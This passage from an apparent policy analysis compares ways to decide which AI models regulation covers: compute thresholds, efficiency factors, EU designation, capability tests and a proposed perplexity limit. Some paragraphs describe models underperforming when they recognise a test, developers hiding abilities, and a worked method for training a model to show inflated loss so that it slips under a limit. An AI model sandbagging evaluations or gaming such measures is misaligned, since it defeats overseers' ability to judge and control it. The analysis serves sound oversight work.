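Suppose the base year is last year and the factor is 3. The efficient model then counts as 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above California's threshold, while the student counts as 9 × 10^25, just below it. The heavy-inference model counts as only 3 × 10^24. The fine-tuned model is harder to classify because almost all its compute comes from a run that another company made with older methods. It exceeds the threshold if the current factor applies to the whole total, but not if the original run keeps the factor from its own year.

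Multiplying everyone's compute by three has the same effect as dividing the threshold by three. The advantage of using a factor is political, because the threshold effectively falls every year without a new vote.

Somebody still has to choose the factor. An agency could estimate it as Epoch AI does, from a capability index and data on training compute, but published rates run from 1.57-fold to 20-fold a year. After three years, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP would count as 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP at the slowest rate, 2.7 × 10^26 at a threefold rate and 8 × 10^28 at the fastest. The agency's choice of method would therefore determine whether the law covered the model. Developers have the best data and would benefit from a low factor, so an agency that relied on their estimates would need a way to check their experiments.

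A separate factor for each developer would be more accurate, because efficiency varies so much between companies and even between one company's models. But the developer would have to reveal its methods, or the regulator would have to infer the factor from how well the finished model performs. Inferring it would be a capability test with the result expressed in FLOP, and would lose the main advantage of compute, which is that developers know it before training. A single factor for all developers, announced a year ahead, would be less accurate but keep that advantage.

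### Designation below the European threshold

The Commission can put a model below 10^25 FLOP into the AI Act's strictest tier if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Annex XIII of the Act lists what it must consider:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or signs of it such as cost, time and energy use
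- the kinds of input and output, for example text, images or biological sequences
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- the model's reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
- the number of registered end users

Apart from the figure of 10,000 business users, the annex gives no scores or weights. The Commission's Joint Research Centre has published outside studies on several of the open questions, including a proposal for identifying high-impact capabilities and a study of reach as a criterion. They appear in the same collection as the study by Erben and colleagues, and none binds the Commission.

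The Commission's scientific panel must identify the provider and give reasons when it warns the Commission about a model. The Commission can request documents and evaluate the model itself. A provider with new and detailed reasons can ask for a reassessment six months after a designation, and again six months after any refusal.

The Commission does not appear to have announced any designation of this kind by December 2026. A designated model would normally appear on the list of systemic-risk models that the Act requires the Commission to publish. The lack of cases isn't strong evidence that the power is useless, because the Commission could not fine providers until August 2026. Without a precedent, nobody knows how much proof the Commission would want or how long a case would take.

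The efficient model and the student are already above the European threshold. Versions with a tenth of the compute would be below it, and the Commission could designate them if it learned what they could do. However, all the models in the example only match a model from a year earlier. If the most advanced models are now more capable than that, the Commission would have to base designation on impact instead. A model with 20,000 business customers might qualify on that ground, but one that a few hundred hackers use probably would not, even though it could be more dangerous.

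The fine-tuned model also raises the question of whom to regulate. The small firm added 0.5% to the original compute, far less than the one-third that the Commission treats as a sign of a new provider. The Commission could still argue that the training changed the model's capabilities significantly. It could evaluate the heavy-inference model with 1,000 attempts per problem, since Annex XIII does not limit evaluations to a single answer.

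### Capability triggers

A capability trigger applies duties to any model that can do a specified dangerous thing, however its developer trained it. Many developers already use such triggers voluntarily. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes safety frameworks in which a company names in advance the capabilities that would pose intolerable risk without adequate safeguards. One example is helping people with basic technical training to create and deploy a biological or chemical weapon. To test for this capability, a company can ask novices to simulate the important steps harmlessly, some with the model's help and some without, and compare their success rates.

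A trigger of this kind could cover all four models in the example because it measures the capabilities the law is meant to address, which compute thresholds and designation criteria only estimate.

But testing the finished model comes too late for duties that have to start during training, such as protecting the model from theft. Developers can test partly trained versions, which helps with a long training run, but tests done before reinforcement learning won't detect a skill that appears only after it. The fine-tuning in the example took so little compute that a firm could finish it before a regulator had heard of the project.

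Good tests are also expensive and can be inconclusive. Suppose 2 of 20 novices succeed without the model and 6 of 20 succeed with it. Even if the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large nearly a quarter of the time. The company would need many more participants to be confident in the result.

Evaluators may fail to bring out abilities that a model has, which researchers call poor elicitation. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post about Anthropic's 2024 model of that name, made this criticism of the pre-release testing by the British government's AI Safety Institute. It inferred that the institute had only shallow access, and warned that users with more time and better techniques might later find dangerous abilities that the testing had missed. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let outside testers turn down or switch off its safety filters. Such filters can hide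 abilities, because a model may refuse to answer a question about weapons that it could answer.

Underperformance can also be deliberate. A developer has a financial reason to want a low score if a high one brings new duties. The model itself may do worse when it recognises a test, and Pachocki expects models to become better at recognising tests. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) suggests that auditors could train a model further to recover abilities its developer had hidden. If a small amount of training on similar tasks raises the score sharply, the model probably already had most of the skill. Auditors need the model's weights to do this, or an owner willing to run the training for them.

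Even an honestly run test can stop being informative as models improve. On MMLU, an exam-style test, GPT-3 scored 43.9%, GPT-4 86.4% and GPT-4.1 90.2%, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a score much above 93% would suggest cheating. A developer can use a low score to argue that its model lacks a dangerous skill, but can't use a score near the ceiling this way, because models of very different ability would all get it. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* warns that this undermines safety frameworks, since companies justify a release partly by showing that a model's risk is below some limit. It suggests testing models on problems that nobody has solved. Those tests would have no such ceiling, but their results would provide little evidence about whether a novice could make a weapon.

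The grant-maker Open Philanthropy concluded that capability evaluations were "not on track" for the role that governments and companies expected them to play. This is a reason to be cautious about a law that relies on tests alone. It is a weaker objection to testing only the models that another filter has selected, because evaluators can then spend more time on each one.

### The perplexity proposal

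In November 2026, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a measure somewhere between compute and capability tests. He suggested that developers agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and promise not to pass each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. One possible condition for passing a limit is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed the proposal. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Pachocki named neither a first limit nor a starting date.

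The proposal concerns voluntary limits on development, but a statute could use the same measure as a trigger. The measure would account for better algorithms, because two models with equal loss would get equal treatment even if one used a tenth of the compute to train. Mowshowitz quotes a member of the research organisation METR who prefers perplexity to compute for this reason. Developers can also forecast loss from smaller runs, so the measure keeps some of the timing advantage of a FLOP count.

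Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, replying on 4 December, welcomed the publication of OpenAI's figures but objected that pre-training loss leaves out what reinforcement learning adds, and that a limit on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026), a Chinese commentary on the reply, gives figures that clearly show what pre-training loss leaves out. The capability scores come from an index that Anthropic uses internally.

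| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.

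A developer could also cheat, as Larsen and colleagues explain, by training a capable model to have a high loss. A model that never produces the letter Z has infinite loss on any text that contains one, however capable it is. An auditor would notice that, but a milder version would be harder to spot. If a model were trained to give a probability of one in a billion to a token that makes up 1% of the test text, each occurrence would have a loss of about 20.7. That would add roughly 0.2 to the average loss, which is about how much OpenAI's published losses have fallen since GPT-3.5.

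Honest developers would also get different numbers for the same performance. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose one company's model divides a passage into 1,000 tokens and another's divides it into 1,300. If both models give the whole passage the same probability and the first has an average loss of 0.80, the second has 0.62. Pachocki expects the next transformative capabilities to appear at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70, so the second company would seem to have passed that point and the first would not. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens removes this difference. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily prepare a common test text.

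The effect on incentives would be harder to fix. Lorica reports that Anthropic also warned in its reply that developers whose pre-training is limited could spend the time finding better ways to train. Larsen and colleagues call the result an overhang, meaning a stock of unused methods that a developer could apply all at once if the limit ended, or that someone could steal. They still think the proposal would do more good than harm, since a delay is worth something even if faster progress follows, and other limits could later cover post-training. This defence is reasonable for an agreement to slow down, but less persuasive for a law that has to decide which finished models need safeguards, because the measure excludes everything that happens after pre-training.

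Of the four examples, a perplexity trigger would therefore cover the efficient model. It would also detect what the student model learned from its teacher during pre-training, but it would not detect the fine-tuning or the repeated attempts.

### Whether to keep compute as a first filter

Dean Ball, who later co-wrote the Carnegie Endowment paper on regulating developers and now works at OpenAI, argued shortly after the veto of SB 1047 that compute thresholds would not last. In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, he wrote that as compute gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more and more small companies, so legislators have to raise it. But developers also learn to use compute more efficiently, so a higher threshold exempts small models that can do what large ones did a year or two earlier. Ball's example was that 18 months after GPT-4's release,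 models with 8 billion parameters matched its original version on important benchmarks. Reasoning models such as o1 made the problem worse.

Ball's newer argument concerned training spread over several data centres. Proposed rules would have made cloud companies identify any customer who rented enough compute to train a regulated model. A developer could split a 10^26 FLOP run equally between four companies, so that each supplied only 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP and had nothing to report. Ball doubted that the most extreme versions would work, because the sites have to exchange enormous amounts of data in sync. Splitting a run also makes the rules harder to enforce without changing how much compute legally counts towards the threshold.

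Transformer replies that a company willing to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model is unlikely to lie to the government about it when there is a good chance of getting caught. This argument is fairly convincing for the largest runs but weaker for a threshold of 10^25, where the final run may cost $7 million to $14 million and many more companies, in more countries, could take the risk.

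The main argument for using compute thresholds is that regulators have little other information before training. Transformer argues that the alternatives, such as the number of users or demonstrated impact, are even less closely related to a model's performance, and that many become known only after release. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* accepts that evaluations will probably find many dangerous capabilities before release, but warns that they could miss new ones in larger models. On that view, high training compute is also a reason to examine a model more closely when tests find nothing.

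Ball and the defenders disagree less than their titles suggest. Ball called thresholds a reasonable approximation for the models that the four largest companies would train "over the next couple years", but objected to basing anything more lasting on them. Those two years have passed, and Anthropic's disclosure shows that a fixed 10^26 line no longer covers all of even one large company's leading models. Transformer did not claim that compute alone was enough. It suggested also requiring tests of any model with capabilities similar to models above the threshold, as some versions of SB 1047 did, and admitted that this was "a bit of a fudge".

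The clause would bring all four example models within the law, but developers of models below the threshold would need a way to know whether it applied to them. They could find out through a short, cheap set of tests for models above a much lower threshold, such as 10^24 FLOP. Only developers whose models did well on these tests would then need to carry out the full evaluations.

The table compares the remedies by applying each one to the four models as described. The designation row instead uses hypothetical versions small enough to fall below the European threshold.

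| Remedy | Efficient model | Distilled student | Fine-tuned model | Heavy inference | Known before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the threshold to 10^25 | Covered, for one to two years | Covered | Model covered, small firm's duties unclear | Missed | Yes |
| Raise the threshold above 10^26 | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Yes |
| A tenth of the largest run | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Only if someone publishes the largest total |
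| Compute adjusted for efficiency, with a factor of 3 | Covered | Narrowly missed | Depends on the factor for the original run | Missed | Yes, if an agency sets the factor in advance |
| EU designation | Possible | Possible | Possible if the change is significant | Possible if the Commission tests many attempts | No |
| Capability trigger | Covered if someone tests it well | Covered if someone tests it well | Covered if the small firm has to test | Covered if the tests allow many attempts | No |
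| Perplexity trigger | Covered | Partly covered | Missed | Missed | Only as a forecast |
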